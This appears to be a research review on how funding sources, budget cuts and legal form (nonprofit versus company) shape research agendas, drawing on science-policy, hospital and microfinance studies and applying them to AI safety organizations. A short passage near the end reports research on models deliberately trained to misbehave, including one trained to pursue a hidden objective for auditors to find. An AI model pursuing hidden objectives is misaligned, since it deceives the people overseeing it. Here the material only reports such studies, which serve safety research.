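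In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data but thought the study had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. Another possibility is that scientists often switch topics because their old work has stopped succeeding, in which case their next papers might have done poorly on any topic.

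*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) shows that young researchers also face a penalty for changing disciplines, even though they have less expertise and reputation to lose. Applicants to PhD programs are at a disadvantage if they come from another discipline, though a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three-quarters of it. Admitted students who changed disciplines are less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

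*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) qualifies Myers's result by showing that scientists change topic more readily when keeping their current one becomes risky. It studied scientists in the US after the government began scrutinizing research links with China, matching 6,926 who had often written papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries. From 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second and moved further from its earlier topics.

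Switching topics seemed to help scientists keep federal funding. Scientists with Chinese co-authors who kept their topics lost funding relative to comparable scientists without such co-authors, while those who switched did about as well as that group. But only senior scientists benefited, and in politically sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, switching was associated with even larger losses. Scientists also had motives other than money. Those with Chinese co-authors were already changing topics before they received any new grant, and many may simply have wanted to avoid investigation.

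The two results are compatible because Myers studied scientists who could ignore an offer and carry on as before, while many of those studied by Li and colleagues could not safely do so. A small AI safety group that has lost its main grant is closer to the position of the scientists in Li's study. If the alternative is to close, it may change topic for much less than an extra $1 million per researcher.

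### When public grants dry up

Federal budgets for narrow research fields sometimes fall suddenly for reasons unrelated to the science. Congress may, for example, earmark money for something else and leave an agency short. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) used such cuts to study what happens when university researchers lose public money. They found 61 funding programs whose budgets fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered, and compared about 1,300 people who had relied on those programs with 16,700 who relied on programs without such a cut. Their records cover everyone on a research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including students and support staff.

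After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. Their federal funding fell by more, but private funding made up some of the difference, rising by 29% in fields where companies pay for any research. The researchers published about 15% fewer papers, with disproportionate losses in basic research and highly cited work. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the additional patents were less cited and less widely useful. These effects came from researchers who had not recently won a grant and so were more likely to need money soon.

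Babina and colleagues think the terms of private funding explain much of this. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialize their results, while companies write contracts that give themselves broad rights. Among patents that went to private companies, more than 40% went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if funding and ownership were unrelated. A drop in productivity alone would have reduced patenting, and a shift toward practical work alone would probably have led researchers to start more companies, but neither happened.

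The chance that researchers who lost grants would found a high-tech startup fell by about 80% of its average level. This weighs against the idea that researchers who lose grants naturally turn into founders. They may need a few years of grant-funded work before they have anything to commercialize, and if a company pays for that work instead, it may own the result. The startup and patent estimates both need some caution because the events are rare. In an average year, only about 0.23% of the people in the sample joined a brand-new high-tech firm, and the same share applied for a patent that was later granted.

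The study's main limitation is that the amount of money and its source changed together. A researcher with 14% less money might cut basic research first, regardless of who provides the rest. The publication records also cover only biomedicine. Babina and colleagues didn't survey researchers about why they had changed their work, as others have done with industry-funded academics.

An older and more lasting cut had similar effects. *Retreating from Science* (Gross) reports that US military funding of university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 became more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. Some began to patent more, but innovation that drew on science appears to have declined across the affected technologies. This is consistent with the idea that a researcher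 can do well in industry while the field loses work that only grants had funded.

### The streetlight effect

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how sensible people can end up searching like the drunk in the old joke, who looks under a streetlight for keys lost in a dark park because that is where the light is. In their explanation, an early result that is good but not the best available is enough to cause this, even without a demanding funder or a mistaken researcher.

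In one of their numerical examples, five researchers choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everyone who picks a project gets its full value, and after the first round everyone learns the value of each project that somebody tried. With no other information, the researchers do best by each trying a different project in the first round. On average, a researcher then gets 3.6 in the first round and about 11 in the second, when all of them can pick the best project found, for a total of about 14.6. The group has a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15.

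Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who picks it twice gets 12. One who explores an unknown project expects 3.6 in the first round. In the second, this researcher has a 20% chance of having found a 15 and otherwise switches to the 6, for an average of 7.8. The total is 11.4, slightly less than 12, so all five researchers choose the known project and nobody finds a 15. Each gets 12 instead of 14.6, because an explorer bears the whole loss from a failed search while everyone shares the benefit of a successful one.

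To test this, Hoelzemann and colleagues had 180 people, mostly students, play a similar game online. Groups of five searched for gems hidden in five mountains over 720 rounds in total. Showing players a medium-value gem at the start reduced the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points. It also made them 56% less likely to find the best gem than players who started with no information, and reduced the group's earnings by about 5%. Showing them a low-value gem made no significant difference.

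Competition weakened the effect. When a gem became worthless after three players had chosen it, the reduction in finding the best gem was smaller and only marginally significant. When only one player could profit from each gem, the effect disappeared.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in studies of the genetic causes of disease. In 1982, scientists found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare condition that causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. They concentrated on that gene for years and did not identify the one responsible until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier, even though the two diseases attracted similar numbers of publications.

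Hoelzemann and colleagues found that diseases with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads. They give two sets of figures for this effect. In their introduction, the gap is 16 percentage points and the delay is 2.8 years, across 3,864 diseases. In their detailed results, the gap is 11 points and the delay is 1.7 years, across 5,519 diseases. The gap was largest, at 17 points, for the diseases with the fewest researchers, and was not significant for those with the most.

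Diseases with promising early leads might also be harder to solve for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers relied on scientists' tendency to start with genes shared with laboratory mice, which are cheaper to study. If many of these genes happen to be moderately relevant to a disease, scientists studying it are more likely to come across a distracting lead early. The researchers again found fewer breakthroughs and longer delays for these diseases. The measure of success remains a weakness. It is a score that rises with the number and credibility of sources linking a gene to a disease, so a gene may count as a breakthrough partly because many people chose to study it.

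### How well the results apply to AI safety

An HHMI scientist typically leads 10 to 25 people, about the size of many AI safety nonprofits. But HHMI chooses scientists with an impressive record of independent work, whereas the leaders of a new safety group may have very little. The European finding about early-career winners is more encouraging for such groups, although those winners had also passed a demanding selection process.

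The right grant length may differ too. Experiments on AI models often take days or weeks, while breeding and studying mice can take years, so a change of direction might produce results sooner than the four or five years it took at HHMI. Funders who expect dangerous AI systems soon may also be unwilling to wait that long. They could still copy HHMI's other terms, such as funding people instead of projects and giving a group time to find new money before support ends.

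Changing topic is probably easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. An engineer who has trained a deception detector can reuse much of the code and nearly all of the skills to build a filter for private data, while a biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and collaborators. Many safety researchers also work for an organization whose director can reassign them, unlike the scientists Myers studied. Both differences make agenda drift in response to funding more likely, but they also make it easier to return to the original problem when funding improves.

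Success is much harder to recognize in AI safety, and this matters most when applying the HHMI and cancer results. Manso's theory, which the HHMI study was designed to test, combines tolerance for early failure with rewards for long-term success. A funder that can't tell whether a group has succeeded after five years can tolerate failure but can't reward success, so an unproductive group might continue for years with little pressure to improve. Citations provide some evidence of success, but a widely cited safety paper may have done little to reduce the risk of serious harm.

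In AI safety, benchmarks act as surrogate endpoints. Companies did more research on slow-moving cancers when they could use a quick substitute for survival, so an accepted test for a problem like deceptive behavior might attract private money to work that companies now avoid. Doctors can eventually check whether patients who do well on a surrogate measure also live longer, but nobody can yet check whether models that do well on a deception benchmark are less likely to cause a catastrophe. If the benchmark is a poor guide to that risk, it will attract money to the wrong work, the danger that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes.

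The findings about federal cuts apply less directly. Patents probably matter less in safety research than in biomedicine, so a company that wanted to keep the benefits of research it funded might keep the code or results private instead of patenting them. Venture capital is also easier to find for AI than for most university research. A safety group that loses its grants may therefore have a better chance of becoming a startup than the researchers in the study by Babina and colleagues, as long as it owns what it has built.

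The streetlight effect could be especially strong in AI safety, since it was strongest where few scientists worked. Researchers also have to judge a method's promise from incomplete evidence, while players in the experiment knew exactly what the visible gem was worth. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that inaccurate or biased information could worsen the problem. Their results on competition raise the possibility that startups would spread out more than nonprofits that share their findings, because startups can't all profit from the same product. But startups would work only on problems that somebody will pay to solve.

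The effect may also explain some apparent cases of drift. Suppose a method for inspecting models produces a moderately good result, and over the next year a dozen groups drop their own ideas to work on the method. The published result alone could explain the move, though critics might blame a large grantmaker that likes the method.

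## Surveys and publication records of sponsored research

Studies of grant terms and budget cuts cover only the scientists whom a particular funder or cut reached. Surveys and publication records cover many more people and give more direct evidence about research topics, but they are harder to interpret because scientists and sponsors choose each other.

### What scientists say about their topics

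Between October 1994 and April 1995, Blumenthal, Campbell, Causino and their colleagues surveyed life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most NIH funding. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 65%. Of those who replied, 28% had industry support for their research. In *The Triple Helix*, Campbell, Koski and Blumenthal (2004) report further results from the same survey.

| | With industry money | Without industry money |
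|---|---|---|
| Took commercial considerations into account when choosing topics | 35% | 14% |
| Reported that their work had led to trade secrets | 14.5% | 4.7% |
| Peer-reviewed articles in the previous three years | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| Had applied for a patent | 42% | 24% |
| Had a product on the market | 26.1% | 10.8% |

The answers about topics are weaker evidence of agenda drift than they may seem. A scientist who picks the more marketable of two equally good projects and one who gives up an important problem for a contract would both report commercial influence. About two-thirds of the sponsored scientists reported none. Blumenthal, Gluck and Louis had found a similar pattern among biotechnology researchers in the 1980s, and warned that their data didn't show that industry money caused it.

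*Industry funding and university professors' research performance* (Gulbrandsen and Smeby, 2005) reports a survey of Norway's tenured professors that received nearly 2,000 replies. Professors with industry money were more likely to call their research applied, and they published more than their colleagues. Applied research isn't necessarily less important, though, and a professor who had always done applied work would give the same answer as one who had recently switched.

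*Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2013) uses a survey in which professors heading 663 German research units in science and engineering rated how much various sources of ideas had shaped their agenda over the previous three years. About 42% rated at least one industry source, such as a company or a trade fair, as highly relevant, although industry supplied only 8.7% of the average unit's budget. Scientific sources such as journals and conferences were highly relevant to 68%. Heads of units that received a larger share of their budget from industry were more likely to say that large companies had influenced their agenda.

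*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* argues that surveys and interviews can miss influences that researchers don't recognize, and that companies can affect the agendas of scientists who have no direct link with them. For example, an AI safety researcher with no company funding may still study a company's model because everyone else in the field uses it.

### Sponsors choose researchers too

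A company that wants a better treatment for diabetes will look for scientists who already study diabetes. Scientists who like practical problems will also be more willing to accept its money. So sponsored scientists would differ from their colleagues even if no sponsor changed anyone's mind.

This alone could explain the American survey's result on topics. In a group of 100 scientists with the survey's proportions, 28 have industry money, and about 10 of them consider commercial prospects. About 10 of the 72 without industry money also consider them. So half of the 20 commercially minded scientists have a sponsor, compared with 18 of the other 80, or 23%. If commercially minded scientists were about twice as likely to get a sponsor, the survey would show the same gap of 35% to 14%.

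The difference in publications has the same problem. Campbell and colleagues suggest that industry money may help scientists publish more, and that companies may seek out the most productive scientists. They suggest both are probably true.

Sponsorship could also shift the field's agenda through selection, without changing what any scientist studies. In the American survey, the 28% of scientists with industry funding wrote about 36% of the articles, ignoring co-authorship. If the funding helped them write more, the literature would move toward topics that interest companies.

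### Topics before and after a patent

One way to deal with this problem is to follow the same scientists over time. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality, and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2006) followed 3,862 randomly chosen academic life scientists through careers between 1968 and 1999. Of these, 473 patented something. The study measured how commercial each scientist's topics were by comparing the words in their paper titles with those used by scientists who had already applied for patents.

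The researchers adjusted for selection with a weighting method similar to the HHMI study's, based on each scientist's estimated chance of applying for a patent in a given year. The adjustment covers only characteristics they could measure, such as a scientist's earlier papers, industry co-authors and university.

A simpler comparison suggested that scientists published 48% more after they began patenting. Adjusting for selection reduced this to about 27%, so selection seems to have accounted for nearly half of the apparent benefit. The papers were no worse than before, and the published 2009 version reports a weak positive effect on quality.

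Patenters' topics changed moderately. Their paper titles became about 9% more similar to those of other patenters. The share of their papers with an industry co-author rose by 29%, which would raise a 10% share to about 13%. They also published slightly more often in journals popular with company researchers.

Scientists were more likely to apply for a patent just after a year in which they had published unusually many papers and moved closer to patentable topics. Azoulay and colleagues infer that patents often follow a new scientific opportunity, which would make the change of topic more like learning than drift. But a scientist who had already decided to make money from research might also change topic a year before applying, so the timing doesn't establish which explanation is right.

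### More basic research, but a smaller share

Practical work can also lead to basic discoveries, or the two can come out of the same project. In 2003 the biologist Sue Lindquist published a paper in *Science* on how a protein linked to Parkinson's disease normally works and what happens when it misfolds. The same issue carried a more applied paper by Lindquist and others, who filed a patent application alongside it for a way of finding substances that make the protein less toxic. Lindquist also co-founded a company to develop drugs for diseases caused by misfolding.

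Thursby and Thursby (2010), in *University Licensing*, looked for this pattern among 4,988 scientists and engineers at 11 American universities in the 1980s and 1990s. They identified commercially active researchers by their invention disclosures, which are reports filed when a researcher thinks a discovery might be worth selling. Nearly two-thirds never filed one. Around the time of a disclosure, the rest published more basic papers than those who never filed, but basic papers made up a smaller share of their output. For example, a researcher who goes from four basic papers out of six to five out of nine publishes more basic research, even though a larger share of their work is applied.

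Thursby and Thursby's evidence is limited because they classified papers by how basic the journal was and could rate only about a third of them. The groups they compared also weren't randomly chosen, and researchers who filed disclosures had more federal and industry funding than those who didn't.

Thursby and Thursby's theoretical model helps explain why basic research might survive commercial incentives. Professors in the model can respond to the prospect of license income by working more, so applied work doesn't have to replace basic work. Basic research falls if the applied work can't be published or if the license income is extremely high.

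A small safety startup could easily meet the first of these conditions. It may test a customer's model under a contract that keeps the results confidential, and its staff may already be working as many hours as they can. Professors also receive a salary whether or not their inventions sell. The finding that commerce and basic research often coexist at universities is therefore more reassuring for university labs than for startups.

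### When industry supplies most of the money

A little industry money seems to have different effects from a lot. In the American survey, scientists who received more than two-thirds of their research support from industry were less productive than those who received a smaller share. Their articles were also less influential than those of scientists with no industry support.

Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, studied academic engineers at 40 British universities between 1986 and 2007. Engineers published the most when about 31% of their government grant money came from projects with an industry partner. For a junior lecturer with government grants but no patents, the estimates imply about 0.95 papers a year with no industry partners, 1.2 at the 31% share and 0.6 when every project had an industry partner. The last figure is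 close to the estimate for a lecturer with no grant at all.

To reduce the effect of selection, the researchers looked at differences in collaboration that came from the number of manufacturing firms near each university and the department's overall industry funding. Before this correction, the harm from very high levels of collaboration looked smaller. The researchers argue that engineers who collaborate heavily tend to be good at finding strong partners, which hides some of the harm. The correction works only if local firms and department funding don't affect an engineer's papers in other ways. That is questionable because a department with more industry money may also have better equipment.

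Counting grants from the previous two years instead of five lowered the peak from 31% to 17%, so 31% isn't a firm estimate for engineering, let alone a safe limit for other fields. The pattern came from applied papers. The share of projects with industry partners had no significant effect on the number of basic papers, another sign that industry contact need not harm basic research.

German evidence on industry funding is less favorable. *Industry Funding of University Research and Scientific Productivity* (Hottenrott and Thorwarth, 2010) studied 678 professors at 46 universities. Those who got a larger share of their budget from industry later published fewer and less influential papers, although other inventors cited their patents more. In Britain, *Fishing for Complementarities* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2013) found that public grants came with an increase in publications, and that industry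 funding made this increase smaller but didn't eliminate it.

The size of the company may also matter. In the German survey of research ideas, Hottenrott and Lawson found that units that drew ideas from large firms later published less and received fewer citations per paper, but they found no such effect for units that drew ideas from small and medium-sized firms. One possible reason is that small firms have less research capacity and so benefit more from basic research. A safety group whose customers are small AI companies might keep more of its own agenda than one that works for a single large developer.

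Moderate consulting also seems to do little damage to research. Fudickar, Hottenrott and Lawson adjusted for which academics choose to consult and found that consulting didn't reduce research output. But academics who consulted more heavily were more likely to stop publishing.

Most of these results measure papers and citations, which can fall even as a researcher does more good, as when an engineer publishes less because a company needs a safer bridge. The results still suggest that the share of a group's budget that comes from companies is more informative than whether the group has taken any company money.

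### Moving a whole field

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, mostly about health. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and showed that industry favored products and activities that companies could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which described strategies for steering whole fields toward topics that supported an industry's legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

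The internal documents are valuable because they show what sponsors intended, even when scientists didn't notice an influence or wouldn't admit to it. They are also unusual, because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages. Companies that have never faced such lawsuits may behave differently.

A sponsor can benefit from research that has nothing to do with its products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a separate study by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry examined lack of physical activity, while only 10% examined highly processed food. Each exercise study could be sound and useful, yet together they would draw attention away from what the sponsors sell. The percentages don't show what the same scientists would have studied otherwise, and a lack of exercise does harm health.

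Sponsors can also change what scientists study by funding new positions, without anyone having to abandon a topic. In November 2018, a month after Canada legalized cannabis, two Canadian universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. Their topics included the drug's medicinal potential, growing the plants in cold climates and the role of cannabis in addressing opioid overdoses.

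An AI company could similarly steer safety research by funding good work on topics such as misuse by criminals, but none on whether the company should slow down its own development.

### What AI researchers at companies and universities study

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, compared the topics of AI papers by companies and universities. They found that research involving companies was less varied and more influential than university research. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, the social and ethical implications of AI, and uses in areas such as health.

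These results fit the prediction that companies stay closer to products, but companies also had far more computing power and hired many of the people who already worked on deep learning. The data predate ChatGPT and the growth of commercial language models. Deep learning's later success makes the early concentration on it look less like a mistake than it might have in 2020, but it is little evidence on whether neglecting work on social effects was a mistake.

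Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the US went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. By the early 2020s, then, even university labs without company funding often depended on companies for the models they studied.

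*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, declined. The researchers also found large gaps in work on medical and financial uses, misinformation and addictive features.

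Again, whether this change is for the worse depends on whose ranking of the risks is right. Commercial incentives could explain the pattern. Alignment methods also make models better at following customers' instructions, while research on addictive features could embarrass a company or reduce its sales.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to predict which safety topics companies would continue to neglect. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Three approaches had few or no papers and, in their judgment, little prospect of stronger commercial incentives:

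- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem
- multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks that arise when several AI systems interact
- safety by design, which aims to build systems that are safe from the start instead of correcting them later

The prediction about model organisms soon looked doubtful. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find that objective. Even if no customer asks for work on a topic, a company may pursue it because its staff think it is important or because it expects to need the results for its future models.

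Both safety counts leave out the small startups and nonprofits where revenue pressure may be strongest. Small groups would also be harder to count, because many publish only a few papers a year, and a group that moves into product work may stop publishing. Tern, the hypothetical deception-research group that turned to chatbot privacy, would drop out of a publication count when it changed its agenda. Tracking the job titles, product releases and code of its five researchers would better show what they worked on, even if they stopped publishing.

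## Does legal form itself matter? Hospitals and microfinance

Most studies of research funding compare funders or funding terms, but seldom the legal forms of the organizations doing the research. Hospitals and microfinance lenders allow a more direct comparison of legal forms because nonprofits and companies do the same work in both fields. They help test whether nonprofit status protects a mission and whether earning revenue erodes it, both of which matter for AI safety groups.

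### Extra money for treating the poor

American hospitals may be public, nonprofit or for-profit. California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients, most of them on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) compares how the three types of hospital responded. Nonprofits responded to the incentive as strongly as for-profits did, and Duggan concluded that the managers of nonprofits were no more altruistic than those of for-profits.

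Public hospitals behaved differently because local governments tended to cut their subsidies when their revenue rose. If the program paid a public hospital an extra $10 million and the county then cut its subsidy by $10 million, the hospital gained nothing by pursuing the money. The donors in Glaeser and Shleifer's model have the same effect because they withdraw a dollar for each dollar a nonprofit earns.

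The strong response doesn't by itself show that nonprofits lacked a mission, because a hospital devoted to the poor would also admit more of them once somebody paid for their care. How hospitals used the money is more revealing. NBER's *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care* reports that California's hospitals received several billion dollars in the program's first five years, and that virtually none of it increased the resources they put into medical care. This is strong evidence against the idea that nonprofit status alone protects a mission.

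### Services that make money and services that lose it

In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz (2005) examined which services hospitals offer and reached a more favorable conclusion about nonprofits. The study covered more than 30 services at urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2000. Horwitz sorted the services by profitability, using published research, interviews and reports on Medicare, and adjusted the comparison for each hospital's size, teaching status, region and surrounding population.

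| Service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable): average chance of offering it | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable): average chance of offering it | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care: change from 1988 to 1996, while it was profitable | +43.4 points | +10.8 points | +13.8 points |
| Home health care: change from 1997 to 2000, after Medicare cut payments | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

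The home health figures are the most informative because they show how the same types of hospital responded to a change in price. For-profits quickly began offering home health care when Medicare paid generously for it, and quickly dropped it after Congress cut the payments in 1997. Nonprofits moved in the same direction, but their increase was only about a quarter as large and their decrease about a fifth as large.

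For-profits can also raise money from shareholders, so they might find it easier to invest in lucrative services. Horwitz tested this by looking at expensive equipment. For-profits were more likely to have machines that break up kidney stones, but not significantly more likely to have MRI scanners, and nonprofits were slightly more likely to have birthing rooms. Horwitz concluded that the types of hospital differ more in their goals than in their access to capital, but noted that licensing rules and other factors also affect what hospitals buy.

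Hospitals reported their own services, and almost 20% didn't respond to the survey. For-profits were overrepresented among the nonrespondents. For-profits may also choose locations where profitable patients live, although the main differences remained when Horwitz compared hospitals within the same region.

Duggan and Horwitz disagree about how strongly nonprofits respond to money, but they measured different decisions. Admitting more Medicaid patients may require little more than a change in admissions policy, whereas opening a heart surgery unit commits a hospital for years. Nonprofits might therefore be as quick as companies to take money that requires little change, but slower to change what they are set up to do. Similarly, an AI safety group might accept a convenient contract without reorganizing its whole research team around it.

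### Competition and hard times

Horwitz also found that nonprofits behaved more like for-profit hospitals when more for-profits operated nearby. In cities where for-profits admitted at least 20% of patients, nonprofits were 5.4 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery than nonprofits elsewhere. From 1994 to 2000 they were also 7.1 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care. Duggan found a similar pattern in California, where nonprofits facing for-profit competition responded more strongly to the payments.

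Horwitz and Nichols mention two possible reasons in *Rural Hospital Ownership*. For-profits may take the most lucrative patients, forcing nonprofits to make up the lost revenue, or some places may favor that kind of hospital. If lost revenue is the reason, a nonprofit that tests AI models could come under similar pressure when startups win its best-paying customers, even if its charter and board stay the same.

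Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols later repeated the comparison of urban hospitals for 2004 to 2019 and found that the difference between nonprofits and for-profits had lasted for decades. Nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals were 9 points more likely, according to Healthcare Dive. But the researchers also wrote that nonprofits eliminated some unprofitable services after the 2008 stock market collapse (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*). Most nonprofit hospitals have small or negative margins, so they can't sustain losses for long. Nonprofit status seems to make managers more willing to support unprofitable work without giving them the money for it.

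Nonprofits may also do the same job more carefully, as the theory of the profit ban predicts. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. The for-profit hospitals were smaller and less likely to be major teaching hospitals, which could explain part of the difference.

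### Public hospitals under private control

Comparisons between hospitals can pick up differences unrelated to ownership. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) instead followed 258 public hospitals that came under private control between 2000 and 2018, and compared them with 802 that stayed public. Before the change, the average privatized hospital ran a loss of about 4% of revenue. Afterwards, revenue per patient rose by about 6%, enough to produce a small surplus. Total admissions fell by 8.4%, and Medicaid admissions fell by nearly 15%. Governments didn't choose these hospitals at random, but before privatization, admissions there had followed much the same trend as at the hospitals that stayed public.

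Nonprofits took over more than 72% of the hospitals, so profit-seeking owners weren't solely responsible for the decline in care for poor patients. The estimates suggest that nonprofit operators cut Medicaid admissions by about 19% and total admissions by almost 15%, while for-profit operators cut Medicaid admissions by about 6% and increased total admissions by nearly 7%. The nonprofits look worse on the number of poor patients treated, but the for-profits look worse on the share of patients who were poor. Duggan and colleagues don't emphasize these comparisons because most of the estimates are imprecise.

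These hospitals changed their legal form, but they also lost the government support that used to cover their deficits. The drop in Medicaid admissions is therefore better evidence for the claim that having to earn revenue erodes a mission than for any claim about nonprofits.

### Do lenders leave poor clients?

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Many started as charities and later became companies. One of the first was the Bolivian lender Prodem, which became the shareholder-owned Banco Sol in 1992. When the Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public, a handful of people made $450 million. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for work in microfinance, argues that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any lending program. Others reply that for-profit lenders will cut their costs, which makes small loans affordable.

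Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested these arguments using the average size of a lender's loans. A small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one but earns less interest, so a lender under financial pressure has a reason to seek clients who can borrow more. Leaving out deposits and risk, their model reduces to

*L = (P + C)/m*

Here *L* is the average loan, *P* is the profit per client, *C* is the cost of serving a client and *m* is the difference between the interest rate the lender charges and the rate it pays for its funds. Suppose *m* is 20% and serving each client costs $50 a year. A lender that wants a profit of $10 per client needs an average loan of $300. If it wants $30, it needs an average loan of $400. But if it cuts the cost per client to $30, it can earn the higher profit with an average loan of $300.

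The study used data from 1998 to 2008 on 379 lenders in 74 countries. Average loan size did not grow over the period or as lenders got older, even though average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas, both signs of reaching poorer people, increased, but lenders reported less of a preference for female clients.

Mersland and Strøm concluded that the industry had not drifted. Still, lenders with higher profits per client made larger loans, which is consistent with Yunus's argument. A rise in costs had about 1.6 times the effect of an equivalent rise in profits. So the pressure to earn money pushed lenders toward better-off clients, but lower costs could offset it. Similarly, an AI safety group that uses cheap AI tools to run its experiments might need fewer contracts to keep its research going.

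The lenders in the study had chosen to be rated, mainly to attract outside funding, so they may not represent lenders that avoided scrutiny. The study also provides little information about legal form. Mersland and Strøm themselves called for research on nonprofits that had become companies.

### Lenders that became companies

In *From NGOs to Banks* (2017), D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues studied 66 lenders that changed from nonprofits to shareholder-owned institutions. Average loan size rose sharply after the change. Lenders also took on more commercial debt and deposits, and returns to shareholders eventually increased. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) also found that loan sizes rose among lenders that were rapidly becoming more commercial, and attributed the increase to a change in their clients.

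Clients may have gained too. The change of form reduced the lenders' portfolio yield, roughly what they earn on each dollar they lend, by 3.9 percentage points, which suggests they charged lower interest rates. It also reduced operating expenses by 1.1 points.

This does not necessarily contradict Mersland and Strøm's prediction that lower costs lead to smaller loans, because a lender that measures expenses as a percentage of the money it has lent looks more efficient when it makes bigger loans. If serving a client costs $50, expenses are 25% of a $200 loan but only 5% of a $1,000 loan. Larger loans also often carry lower interest rates, so part of the fall in yield could come from serving richer clients.

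Of the microfinance studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that changing legal form can change whom an organization serves. But most of the lenders also came under banking regulation and gained new sources of money, so the study can't show how much of the change came from having shareholders.

### What average loan size can hide

CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* calls it a serious mistake to treat larger loans as proof of mission drift. A lender usually gives new clients small loans because it doesn't yet trust them, and lends them more after they have repaid. Its average loan size can therefore rise even if it keeps the same poor clients for ten years. Armendáriz and Szafarz accept loan size as a measure of poverty only "for the sake of argument."

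A lender may also take on richer clients to pay for serving poor ones. Suppose it has 1,000 poor clients who borrow $200 each, then adds 500 shopkeepers who borrow $1,000 each. The average loan rises from $200 to $467, even though it still serves every poor client. If the lender instead drops 500 of its poor clients and adds only 250 shopkeepers, the average also rises to $467. Average loan size therefore doesn't show whether a lender kept all its poor clients or dropped half of them.

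Mersland and Strøm acknowledge the weakness of averages and suggest two alternatives: the percentage of clients below a poverty line, and the average loan to new clients. Neither would distinguish the two cases in this example, because two-thirds of the clients are poor in both and all the new clients are shopkeepers. The difference appears only in a count of the poor clients. Loan size can also miss harm, such as when a lender raises interest rates without changing the size of its loans.

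Measures of agenda drift in AI safety can mislead in the same way. If a group of ten researchers hires ten product engineers or moves five of its researchers into product work, the share of its staff doing research falls to 50%, but only the second change reduces the amount of research. As with the basic papers that Thursby and Thursby counted, a study should therefore measure both the amount of work on the original problem and its share of the total.

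### Why research is harder to compare

A count of researchers still wouldn't show whether they were working on the right problem. Hospitals are easier to study because a psychiatric emergency unit is either open or closed, and insurers' payments roughly indicate whether it makes money. But profitability is a poor guide to importance, since open-heart surgery is lucrative and also saves lives. According to Medical Economics, Horwitz and Nichols could not conclude in their later study that any type of hospital offered a better mix of services.

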